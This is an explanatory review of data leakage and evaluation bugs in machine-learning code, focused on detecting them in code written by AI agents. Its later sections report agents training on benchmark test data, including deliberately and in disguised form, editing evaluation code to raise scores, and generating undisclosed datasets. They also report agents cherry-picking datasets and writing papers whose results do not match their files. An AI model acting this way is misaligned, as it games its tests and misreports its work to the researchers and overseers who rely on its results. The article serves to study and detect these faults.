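# Automated Detection of Data Leakage and Evaluation Bugs in Machine-Learning Code Written by AI Agents

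## What is data leakage, and what forms does it take?

Data leakage is an error in machine-learning experiments in which a model, or the procedure that scores it, receives information that would not be available in the situation the score is meant to describe. It usually makes the score too high. The error is common in research done by people, and it matters more now that AI agents (language models that plan, write and run code over many steps with little supervision) carry out such experiments faster than people can read the code. Automated detection means using software to look for leakage and related mistakes in the code, the data or the written results.

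*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in about twenty lines of code. The program creates 200 rows of data, each with 10,000 features (input columns, such as a patient's age or blood pressure), and fills them with random noise. It then randomly gives each row one of two labels. There is nothing to learn, so no model should do better on fresh rows than chance, an accuracy of 0.5. Next, the program picks the 25 features most strongly associated with the labels, splits the rows into a training set for fitting the model and a test set for scoring it, and reports an accuracy of 0.76.

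The mistake is choosing the columns before setting aside the test set. A column of noise rarely has a correlation of exactly zero with the labels. With 200 rows, the correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07 (one divided by the square root of 200), so the best 25 of 10,000 columns will have correlations of roughly 0.2 or more, positive or negative, by chance. The program computes these correlations over all 200 rows, including the 50 test rows. The chosen columns therefore tend to have correlations of the same sign in the training and test rows, because a column whose signs differed would have been unlikely to make the top 25. The model learns these chance correlations from the 150 training rows, applies them to the 50 test rows and gets 38 of them right.

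scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, a page in the documentation of a widely used Python library, runs nearly the same program in both orders. With the split first and the selection done on the training rows alone, the accuracy is 0.5. The program still finds 25 lucky columns, but their luck stops at the edge of the training set.

In cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine of them and tests it on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the ten scores. This does not prevent leakage if the researcher has already used all the data to select features. Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* explain that features chosen this way have some correlation with the answer in every part, including the one held out for testing. The researcher has to select features again in each round, using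 only the nine training parts.

### Why models need unseen data

Researchers split their data because models can overfit. A model can fit its training rows too closely, including their accidental patterns, and then do badly on new rows. Researchers can't detect this from the score on the training rows alone, so they score the model on rows that were not used to build it.

Developers usually split a single dataset into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set during development to compare variants, such as different algorithms or numbers of features, and score the final choice once on the test set. Validation and test rows look alike and go through the same functions, and they differ only in how the developer uses them. Yang and colleagues describe the requirement behind the split as non-interference, which means that training should be entirely independent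 of the data later used to evaluate the model. The random-data program breaks this requirement, which one can check by hand. If the labels of the test rows are changed, the program will select different columns and train a different model.

Definitions of leakage vary in breadth. *Leakage in data mining* (2012), an early attempt to formalise the problem, described leakage as information about the target (the thing to predict) that should not be legitimately available. scikit-learn defines it as building a model with information that would not be available at prediction time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use a broader definition that includes any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from data collection, sampling or preprocessing. Their definition covers cases in which no test row reaches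 the training code. They sort leakage into eight types, and most later work starts from their list.

### Test data in the training process

The simplest form of leakage is to have no test set and score the model on the same rows it was trained on. A 2001 review of research on family relations found this error in all 15 papers it covered, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, where Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of reviews that found leakage.

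Joint preprocessing, which means preparing the training and test data together by steps such as scaling columns or filling gaps, is easier to overlook. If a program divides a column by its average, and the average includes the test rows, then those rows have influenced the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is oversampling, a remedy for rare outcomes in which software adds artificial rows that resemble the rare ones. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) examined studies that predict premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The public dataset has 300 recordings, only 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early, and many studies had reported near-perfect prediction. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt eleven of these studies and came close to the published results only when they oversampled before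 splitting the data. Oversampling before the split puts artificial rows modelled on test recordings into the training set, and it also puts some artificial rows into the test set.

They also tried the procedure on pure noise and measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Oversampling before splitting the data gave 0.95, while splitting first gave 0.48.

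Yang and colleagues would instead classify this example as overlap leakage, because rows derived from test rows appear in the training data. They reserve the term preprocessing leakage for steps that learn something from the test rows, such as an average or a choice of columns. Their scheme is more convenient for automated detection, since a program has to look for shared rows in one case and a shared statistic in the other. Kapoor and Narayanan treat feature selection on training and test rows together, the fault in the random-data program, as a separate type, while Yang and colleagues count it as preprocessing leakage.

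Duplicates, the fourth type, also create overlap between training and test sets, but the cause can lie in the dataset rather than the code. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) examines DermaMNIST, a popular set of small images of skin lesions. Its source contains 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions, because doctors photographed many lesions from different angles or at different magnifications. The makers of DermaMNIST split the images without keeping those of the same lesion together. Abhishek and colleagues found an overlap of 886 images, from 641 lesions, between the training and test sets.

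Most of that overlap was easy to find once they had the file names, because the source lists an identification number for each lesion. They found 18 more pairs that showed the same lesion under two different numbers by using a program to compare images by similarity and then checking the results by eye. The human check was needed because many of the most similar pairs the program proposed showed different lesions.

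### Features that give the answer away

Kapoor and Narayanan's fifth type of leakage is the illegitimate feature, an input that would be unavailable when the prediction must be made or that is a proxy for the outcome being predicted. They mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took medication for it.

One example of leakage comes from predicting which software builds will fail, which would save computing time. A build is an automatic run that compiles and tests a program after each change. Mishra, Rangari and colleagues (2026), in *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage*, used 100,000 builds from a standard dataset whose columns include how long the build ran and how many tests failed, neither of which is known before the build has run. Removing such columns lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.73%. On a second, newer dataset,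 the drop was just 0.48 points. Mishra and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the newer platform, whose project data they consider more informative. A simpler explanation may be that the second dataset had no outcome columns to begin with, since they removed only four counts that change over time, such as a project's stars.

The training and test data in these experiments can be cleanly split, with no duplicated rows and no statistics shared between them. The code of a leaky model may differ from that of a sound one only in the name of a column, and even the name may not show whether the feature is legitimate. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of medical models, notes that many of them use the laboratory values that define the disease, which is acceptable for classifying patients now but misleading as evidence of early prediction. Kapoor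 and Narayanan do not subdivide this type of leakage because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and on knowledge of the field.

### A test set that does not match the claim

The remaining three types concern a test set that differs from the data about which the researcher makes a claim.

Temporal leakage arises when a prediction for one time uses information that became available only later. Kapoor and Narayanan say that if a model is meant to predict the future, the test set should contain nothing from before the training set. Ordinary cross-validation breaks this rule whenever the rows have dates, because it shuffles them, and the model may train on data from 2016 and be tested on data from 2014. Features can also contain later information. Mishra and colleagues describe running averages whose window extends past the build in question, an error that accounted for 4.4%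 of the inflation they measured, or about two thirds of a percentage point. Their columns for running time and failed tests also contain information that became available only later, so the types of leakage on the list overlap.

Group leakage, also called non-independent samples, occurs when related rows fall on both sides of the split although the claim is about new cases. In *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, Cang and Sun (2026) worked with 34,000 brain cells from 85 donors, 40 of whom had dementia. Each cell is labeled with its donor's diagnosis, so if a program splits the cells at random, the training set contains cells from the same donors as the test cells, with the same labels. Their model classified 74 of the 85 donors correctly under a random split and 59 when they kept all of a donor's cells on the same side.

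A control experiment strongly supports this explanation. Cang and Sun shuffled the diagnoses among the donors, which removed any real link between cells and disease. With a random split, predictions still matched the shuffled diagnoses for about 75 donors, evidently because a model can recognise which donor a cell came from. When all of each donor's cells were kept on the same side of the split, performance fell to chance.

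Sampling bias, the last type, is the most debatable. Kapoor and Narayanan give two examples. Models that detected pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did not generalise to another because of subtle differences in how the hospitals make their images, and a study of autism excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not call this leakage, but they include it because it has the same cause, a spurious correlation, and the same effect, an inflated score. One can object that nothing has leaked in the usual sense in the hospital example, because the score may be correct for the first hospital and the error lies in what someone concluded from it. Kapoor and Narayanan do separate sampling bias from a model's ordinary failure to generalise to a different population, but the distinction depends on what the paper claims,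 which a program cannot determine from the data.

### Repeated use of the test set

Multi-test leakage, as Yang and colleagues call it, is common but has no separate heading among the eight. It occurs when a researcher or agent trains many variants of a model, scores each on the test set and reports the best. No test row enters the training code, but information from the test set still affects the result because the researcher or agent uses the scores to choose a model.

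Suppose, as a bad case, that 20 models guess at random between two labels on a test set of 100 rows. Each model has a true accuracy of 0.5, but its measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the models err independently, the best of the 20 will score about 0.59 on average. The gain is smaller for real variants of one model, because they make similar errors, and for larger test sets. Even then, the winning score is no longer an independent measure of accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that data used repeatedly for evaluation are validation data, whatever their name in the code, and that a sound final score needs rows nobody has used yet.

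*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) instead classifies leaks by the statistical mechanism (estimation, selection or memorisation) that sets the size of the error. This helps predict how large the error will be, but the eight types together with multi-test leakage are more useful for detection, where it matters more where the fault is visible.

### How common it is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which other researchers had reported errors in their own fields, rather than looking for leakage in a random sample of papers. In 2023 they had 22 such reviews from 17 fields, with 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the Princeton University list had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* still gives the same total in April 2026.

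They call their count a lower bound, with good reason, because most reviews examine only the text of a paper and many errors show only in the code. The total is also a poor measure of how often leakage happens, because people write such reviews where they suspect trouble. The share of affected papers ranges from 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction to 3 of 15 in one medical review. The count also depends on the criteria. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), the preprint of the same study, counted 329 papers. It listed all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 chest imaging as affected, while the later table lists 16.

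### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on civil war prediction to find out whether leakage changes conclusions. Several papers in that field had reported that newer methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, far outperform logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical model. Of the 124 papers found in a search, 12 focused on predicting civil war, scored their models on a train-test split, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed the complex models performed better. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three of them and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

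The appendix to the preprint traces the leak in the earliest of the four papers, by Muchlinski and co-authors, to the way they filled in missing data. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. They filled the gaps with a program that processed training and test rows together and whose input included the correct label, war or peace, for each test row. The filled-in values therefore contained information about the labels, in a form that suited random forests better than logistic regression. For the share of agricultural exports in the economy, for instance, the filled-in values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow band. A random forest can isolate such a band, whereas logistic regression can only raise or lower its prediction steadily as a variable grows.

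When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps without the test rows, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64, below the best logistic regression's 0.68. Two later papers reused the filled-in dataset and so repeated the error. Correcting it in one of them lowered the best complex model from 0.94 to 0.82, while the best logistic regression barely changed, at 0.81. Training on the years before 1988 and testing on the later ones also removed the temporal leak, and the complex model then scored 0.77 against 0.80 for logistic regression. The fourth paper used illegitimate features, including other researchers' counts of the civil wars then in progress. Without these features, its boosted decision trees reached an accuracy of 0.974, compared with 0.975 for a rule that repeats last year's outcome.

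The corrected figures are unreliable estimates of how well anyone can predict civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend testing on data with 95% of the values missing, and that test set contained only 19 outbreaks of war in 896 rows. But the study does show that the claimed advantage had no support.

It also shows how such an error can go unnoticed. The paper did not report how much data was missing, so even a careful reader could not have found the problem without examining the code and data together. Two published critiques of the paper missed it, and it remained in the code that Muchlinski and co-authors revised in response.

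### Evaluation bugs and how to measure detection

An evaluation bug is any error in code or reporting that makes a stated score differ from what it is said to measure, and leakage is one kind. Some evaluation bugs make a model look worse than it is. In an example from the scikit-learn documentation, the training data is scaled but the test data is not, and the mean squared error is 62.80 instead of 0.90. In other cases, the score is calculated correctly but misinterpreted. Vandewiele and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts a full-term birth is 87.25% accurate on the premature-birth data. A paper that presented this figure as skill in detecting premature births would be misleading, even without leakage.

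Software can look for such faults in several ways. Static analysis applies fixed rules to the code without running it. A dynamic check runs the code and inspects the data or outputs, for instance to see whether a training row also appears in the test set. A language-model reviewer is a language model prompted to flag errors in the code, logs or finished report.

Yang and colleagues built a static analysis tool that detects only overlap, preprocessing and multi-test leakage. They argue that these can be found from the code without understanding what the data mean, while illegitimate features and wrong splits of dependent rows cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on people for these two, asking them to justify their choices on a form with 21 questions.

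Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate measure how well a detector works. Yang and colleagues ran their tool on 94 notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) and checked each one for the three kinds of leak, which makes 282 items. By their own reading, 59 of the items had a fault. The tool raised 41 flags, and 40 were right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 40 of 41, or 98%. Recall is the share of faults that the detector flags, 40 of 59, or 68%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags, 1 of 223, or 0.4%.

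Precision depends on how common faults are, so a figure measured on one collection of code may not hold for another. In this trial, about one item in five had a fault. If only one in a hundred did, and the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 60% of its flags would be correct. That estimate is based on a single false alarm in the trial, and a second would have lowered it to about 43%.

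## What leaks and evaluation bugs have been found in code written by agents?

Inspections of agents' code have found preprocessing, overlap and multi-test leakage, and evaluation bugs such as test data that an agent made up and did not mention. These inspections cover only a handful of systems and a few kinds of task, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

A misleading score can also have causes outside the agent's program. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes leakage inside a program from two such causes: the agent may have had access to winning solutions for the task, or the task may have appeared in its language model's training data. In both cases the program can be sound, so checking the code won't reveal the problem.

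### Habits from competition code

The clearest case of preprocessing leakage comes from Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026), in *SEMPIPES*, a February paper on using language models to write data-preparation steps. While working with agents, they often found programs that join the training and test tables and then scale columns or fill gaps in the combined table. They cite six leaky files that others can check in the public repository of CatDB, a system that generates machine-learning programs. Three are by CatDB and three by AIDE, a well-known agent for the same job, on subjects such as bike sharing and house sales.

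They call this inspection superficial and non-exhaustive. They do not say how many files they opened or which language models wrote them, so the six examples cannot be used to estimate how often these problems occur. The repository was the only generated code they could find. The maintainers of MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, had refused to release records of agents' runs, and another project had not answered a similar request by January 22, 2026.

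Ovcharenko and colleagues suspect that language models learned to join the training and test tables from Kaggle code. Kaggle contestants usually receive the test rows without the answers, and are ranked by how well they predict those rows. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the agents' instructions may also contribute, since AIDE's prompt steers it towards Kaggle-style tasks. Joining the tables is arguably fair in a contest, because the score describes performance on rows that every contestant already has. It becomes leakage when someone treats the score as an estimate of performance on rows that arrive later. Software can detect the joined tables, but a person has to specify whether the score is meant for the contest's test rows or for later ones. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes another agent for such tasks, which has a built-in checker for preprocessing leaks.

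### A task with a ceiling on honest accuracy

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran controlled experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. They used the systems' default language models, except that they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's o3-mini for writing code in The AI Scientist v2.

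The task was invented so that no language model could have seen it before. Each row is a string of symbols, and each symbol has a shape and a colour. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the correct label is accept or reject. The systems received 20,000 training rows, 5,000 validation rows and 10,000 test rows.

Luo and colleagues tested for any use of test data in training by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the training, validation and test sets or only in the last two. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, the predictions of a model that has learned the rule perfectly will differ from all of them, and it will score 80%. Because the flips are random, a model can score much higher only by using information about the test labels. With 10,000 test rows, chance will rarely raise the score by more than one percentage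 point.

Luo and colleagues list 20 runs of each system. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% where the ceiling was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, with four scores between 97% and 100%. The systems had changed the data, and the code showed no training on test rows. In some runs they used only part of the dataset, and in others they generated a new one. A random part of the dataset would contain about the same share of flipped labels as the whole, so the scores of 100% probably come from generated data with no flipped labels.

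One Agent Laboratory run reached 66% accuracy, below the ceiling, even though the system had invented its dataset. The reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and the papers by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted it too. This is an evaluation bug, not leakage. The accuracy may be correct for the data the program used, but the paper presents it as a result on different data.

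Comparing scores with the ceiling reveals only large leaks. Nine of the 20 Agent Laboratory runs scored below 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and a leak that added ten points to one of those scores would have gone unnoticed. The task also left little room for the mistake that Ovcharenko and colleagues describe, because the data came already split and had no missing values to fill or numerical columns to scale. The two findings are therefore compatible.

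### Overlap in generated data

Data that an agent generates can contain leaks. One paper written by The AI Scientist v2 used arithmetic expressions such as 3+5 as data. The system's developers reviewed the code and found that it drew the training and test expressions at random from the same small pool. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that when they repeated the procedure ten times, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set on average.

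The true overlap was probably close to 100%. The published code combines two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator, which gives 162 possible expressions for the two operators in the developers' check. They drew 1,000 training expressions, so any given expression had only about a 0.2% chance of being left out, and nearly every test row should have had a copy in the training set. Counting each shared expression once, about 115 in all, and dividing by the 200 test rows does give 57%, but many of those rows repeat one another. If the developers counted this way, their leak check had an evaluation bug.

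### Choosing candidates by their test scores

Luo and colleagues found that both systems use test scores to choose between experiments, though they found no training on test rows. Each system tries several candidates, and an automatic scoring step that has access to the test results picks the most promising one.

To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran the scoring step ten times on each version of each project, or 200 trials per version. If the test scores played no part, the choices should be about the same in both versions.

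| System | Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

With the scores reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score and the best test score about half the time. The effect may be larger than in Agent Laboratory because The AI Scientist v2 compares all five candidates at once, which makes the highest test score stand out, while Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately.

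This is multi-test leakage, but the experiment does not show how much it inflates the papers' results. Validation and test scores usually agree in ordinary work, and picking the best of five equally good candidates by their scores on 10,000 test rows would add only about half a point. The ceiling test would not detect a gain that small. The leakage comes from the design of the systems, which pass test results to the scoring step, so a better language model would not necessarily remove it.

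Luo and colleagues also looked for cherry-picking of datasets. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when the prompt included the best earlier results. It then made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the prompt left those results out.

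They also offered the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and added label noise that made one look worse. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which measure the prompt listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs.

### Agents built on newer models

Several studies from 2026 ask agents instead to improve a small language model, and the typical leak is a benchmark's test questions in the training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to raise such a model's score on a benchmark. It forbade training on the test data and used a language-model reviewer to check each run's code and data. In an extended evaluation, the reviewer raised 23 flags for such training, spread over five agents.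 Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest overall, received 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Rank and colleagues caution that the reviewer may have missed some cases and flagged others wrongly.

Some of the reported cases look like mistakes. The public copy of BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, has a subset named "train" that contains the evaluation data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it for training. A checker that relied on the subset's name would have passed this code. Opus 4.6 once used a public collection of programming exercises that included problems derived from HumanEval, the programming benchmark that would be used to test its model.

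Other cases are hard to explain as accidents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 once copied test problems into its training data and changed only the function names. A detector does not have to establish intent, but disguised copies are harder to detect because a search for exact matches can miss them.

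*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-max and GLM-5.3 each had 15 runs of up to 24 hours to improve a small model and the software that connects it to its tools. An auditing agent examined every run's commands, file access, training data and network logs, and the researchers reviewed what it flagged. They confirmed violations in 22 of the 75 runs: seven each for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, six for Qwen3.8-max, two for Claude Opus 5 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

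All 22 runs accessed prohibited data, but only six trained on it. The larger number includes violations such as reading files outside the assigned folder, so six is the better count of leaks into training. The true count may be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the evidence that the auditing agent flagged.

The software around a language model also affects how often it breaks the rules. In *RSI-Master* (September 2026), Du, Yang and colleagues ran several agent programs on the same model, Kimi K3, and checked every experiment they submitted. Claude Code broke the rules in 8.2% of its submissions and Codex in 32.9%. Across the agents, changes to the evaluation were the most common violation, followed by problems with where the data came from and access to the test set. Rank and colleagues saw an example of the first in early trials, when an agent edited the evaluation software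 to raise its score. Du and colleagues report 0% for their own system, but they were promoting it against these competitors, so an independent count would be useful.

### Papers that do not match their results

When an agent also writes the paper, it can introduce errors after the experiment has finished, even if the experiment itself is free of leakage. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared 117 agent-written papers, 39 per agent, with the code and output files behind them. The study found results that did not match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% of those by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% of those by Kimi Code with K2.5.

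Agents can also take results from the wrong files or model versions. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that failed to generate the data it needed, then searched the computer and copied files that earlier agents had computed. In another run, a Claude Code agent picked its results from incompatible versions of a model.

A larger review covers FARS, an automated system that produced 166 papers. According to *FARS* (2026), volunteer experts reviewed 140 of them with access to the code, logs and raw outputs, and flagged integrity problems in 39. The review form listed eight kinds of problem, from invented citations to flawed experimental design, but had no separate entry for leakage.

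### No representative rate

Nobody has yet established how often agents' code leaks in general. The studies count different things, which affects the rates they report. Xiao and colleagues ran Kimi K3 through Claude Code and confirmed violations in 7 of 15 runs, while Du and colleagues used the same combination and found violations in 8.2% of submissions. These figures may well be consistent, because an agent can submit many experiments in one run, and a single violation counts against the whole run.

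The tasks are not typical either. An agent that must raise a benchmark score within hours, and can download the test questions, has more opportunity to cheat than one that analyses a company's sales. Some tests also deliberately place agents in dilemmas about research integrity. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 34.2% rate of failed or flawed outputs over 231 runs of this kind. To estimate a representative rate, researchers would need to check a random sample of ordinary agent-written programs for every kind of leak. They have come closer to this with notebooks written by people.

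### How agents differ from human authors

Agents can try many more candidates than people can. In one CoEvoBench run, Claude Opus 5 scored one version of its program 35 times and a later version 22 times, always on the same 51 tasks. The final program from a GPT-6 Astra run solved 42 of the 51 tasks the agent had used to compare candidates, but only 22 of 51 test tasks. Xiao and colleagues could report the lower figure because they had reserved the test tasks for a single final evaluation. Without separate test tasks, the agent would have reported the higher figure.

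Agents also learn habits from public code. If Ovcharenko and colleagues are right about Kaggle, many programs by different agents will contain the same faulty pattern. That would make the error easier to detect, since one rule can catch many copies. Mistakes by human programmers probably vary more, although people learn from Kaggle too.

The third difference, which helps the auditor, is that the software running an agent can save every command, file and score, whereas a person rarely keeps a full record of abandoned attempts. This record can reveal that a reported result was the best of 50 attempts, which the final program may not show. Luo and colleagues found that a language-model reviewer detected faults far better when given the logs and code than when given the paper alone.

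Outsiders often cannot get these logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

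## How much does each kind of leak inflate a score?

Some leaks account for a whole reported result and others change nothing, so a detector is more useful if it ranks leaks by their likely effect. Agents write enough programs to produce a great many flags, and someone has to read the code behind each one. A correct flag on a harmless leak wastes that person's time just as a false alarm does.

### A comparison across 2,047 datasets

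Simon Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports the broadest measurements, covering 2,047 public binary classification datasets with a median of 1,901 rows and a median of 18 features. For each leak, Roth ran a correct and a leaky version of the same experiment, using the same five-fold cross-validation, and measured the difference in AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

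Roth also gives a standardised effect, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across datasets. It measures how consistent a leak's effect is more than how large it is. For example, a leak that added almost exactly 0.001 to every score would have a very large standardised effect but no practical importance.

| Leak | Average change in AUC | Standardised effect |
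|---|---|---|
| Scaling columns before the split | 0.000 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 | 0.46 |
| Training on copies of evaluation rows (10% duplication) | +0.004 to +0.024 | 0.372 to 1.112 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | +0.040 | 0.929 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 | 0.885 |

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes during training. The range for copied rows comes from six algorithms. The standardised effect is largest for decision trees, which can memorise individual rows.

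Fitting a scaler on the test rows as well as the training rows barely inflates the score, because the test rows shift a column's average only slightly and the scaler doesn't use the labels. Roth tried nine variants of such steps, and none raised AUC by as much as 0.005. By this measure, scaling the training and test data together, a habit Ovcharenko and colleagues found in agents' code, is usually harmless.

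The 0.040 for repeated test use is harder to interpret because part of the gain is real. Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, and some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain on a dataset of median size, using the gain from random seeds as a measure of pure luck. But in a second experiment in the same paper, the gain from ten seeds was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. If 0.016 is right, luck accounts for only about 40% of the 0.040. Choosing by test score still gained 0.035 on datasets cut to 100,000 rows, where luck should have almost vanished.

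When the leaky procedure tried only one configuration, it had nothing to choose between, so the average difference should have been zero. It was −0.021, which Roth attributes to noise, but an average over 2,047 datasets is too precise for noise to explain it. The two procedures probably differed in some other way as well, so 0.040 is a rough estimate.

Roth also has an interest in the results, because *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites them in support of Roth's own software package, which rejects code containing these leaks. The experiments did not use the package, and the scaling result does not help the case for it, since one of its four rules exists to prevent that leak. Still, the raw result files were not yet public when the paper appeared, and an independent replication would be valuable.

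### Choosing the best of many candidates

Luo and colleagues found two agent systems choosing by test score, and the inflation this causes can be calculated. Suppose an agent has 20 candidate programs, each with a true accuracy of 0.80, and scores them all on 1,000 test rows. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points.

Each candidate has about a 3.4% chance of scoring more than 1.82 standard errors too high. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that none of the 20 does so is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so the best score is more than 1.82 standard errors too high about half the time. On average, the best score is 1.87 standard errors too high, which makes the winner look about 2.4 points too good, although it is no better than the other 19.

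In general, the inflation is the standard error times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give this maximum as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. They warn that a common shortcut, √(2 ln K), is too high when K is small; for four candidates it gives 1.67.

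Real candidates seldom err independently. If a test set happens to contain many easy rows, every candidate scores too high, and this shared luck does not favour one over another. Only the luck that separates the candidates inflates the winner's score. If any two candidates' errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For 1,000 test rows and a true accuracy of 0.80, the formula gives the following inflation in percentage points:

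| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Going from 20 candidates to 500 inflates the score less than going from one to 20. The size of the test set matters more, since cutting it to a tenth makes every figure in the table about three times as large.

Different models can make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which would cut the inflation by a little more than a third. An agent's candidates are often small changes to a single program, so their errors are probably even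 more correlated.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation in their own software, Orcetra, which tries dozens of models in a minute and originally reported the best test score. Using the shortcut and ignoring correlation, they calculated an upper bound of 1.30 points, but the inflation they measured was at most 0.27 points. They attribute the difference to the models sharing test rows, which makes their scores correlated. Part of the difference also comes from the shortcut, which is about a quarter too high for 40 candidates.

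How serious a leak is depends partly on how small a difference the author claims to have found. Even 0.27 points mattered here, because Orcetra's median lead over the better of two rival programs was only 0.10 points. Choosing by test score raised Orcetra's share of wins on 104 datasets from 32.7% to 37.5%. Most of its apparent advantage came from a different evaluation bug, in which it ran for a median of 120 seconds when the limit was 60.

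### Agents that try hundreds of programs

The calculation assumes that the agent wrote all its candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, an agent reads each score before deciding what to try next, which in theory can cause much more inflation. Mania and colleagues note that a simple strategy, similar to selectively combining K models, can inflate a score by on the order of √(K/n), where n is the number of test rows. For candidates written in advance, the inflation is only on the order of √(log K / n).

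Agents do not seem to overfit the validation set in ordinary work. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Aaron Roth and Wu (2026) ran agents built on Claude Opus for up to several hundred rounds on eight tasks. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set of at least 5,000 examples. These scores stayed close to those on held-out data.

The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. In several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to reward memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score, often because the agent had trained on validation examples. This makes access to the evaluation rows a more serious warning sign for a detector than a long list of scores, at least when the evaluation set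 is large.

Feedback from scores alone can inflate a result when the question set is small. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep any version that scored higher. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the models used 16 questions to choose between versions, and 1 to 5 points too high when they used 256.

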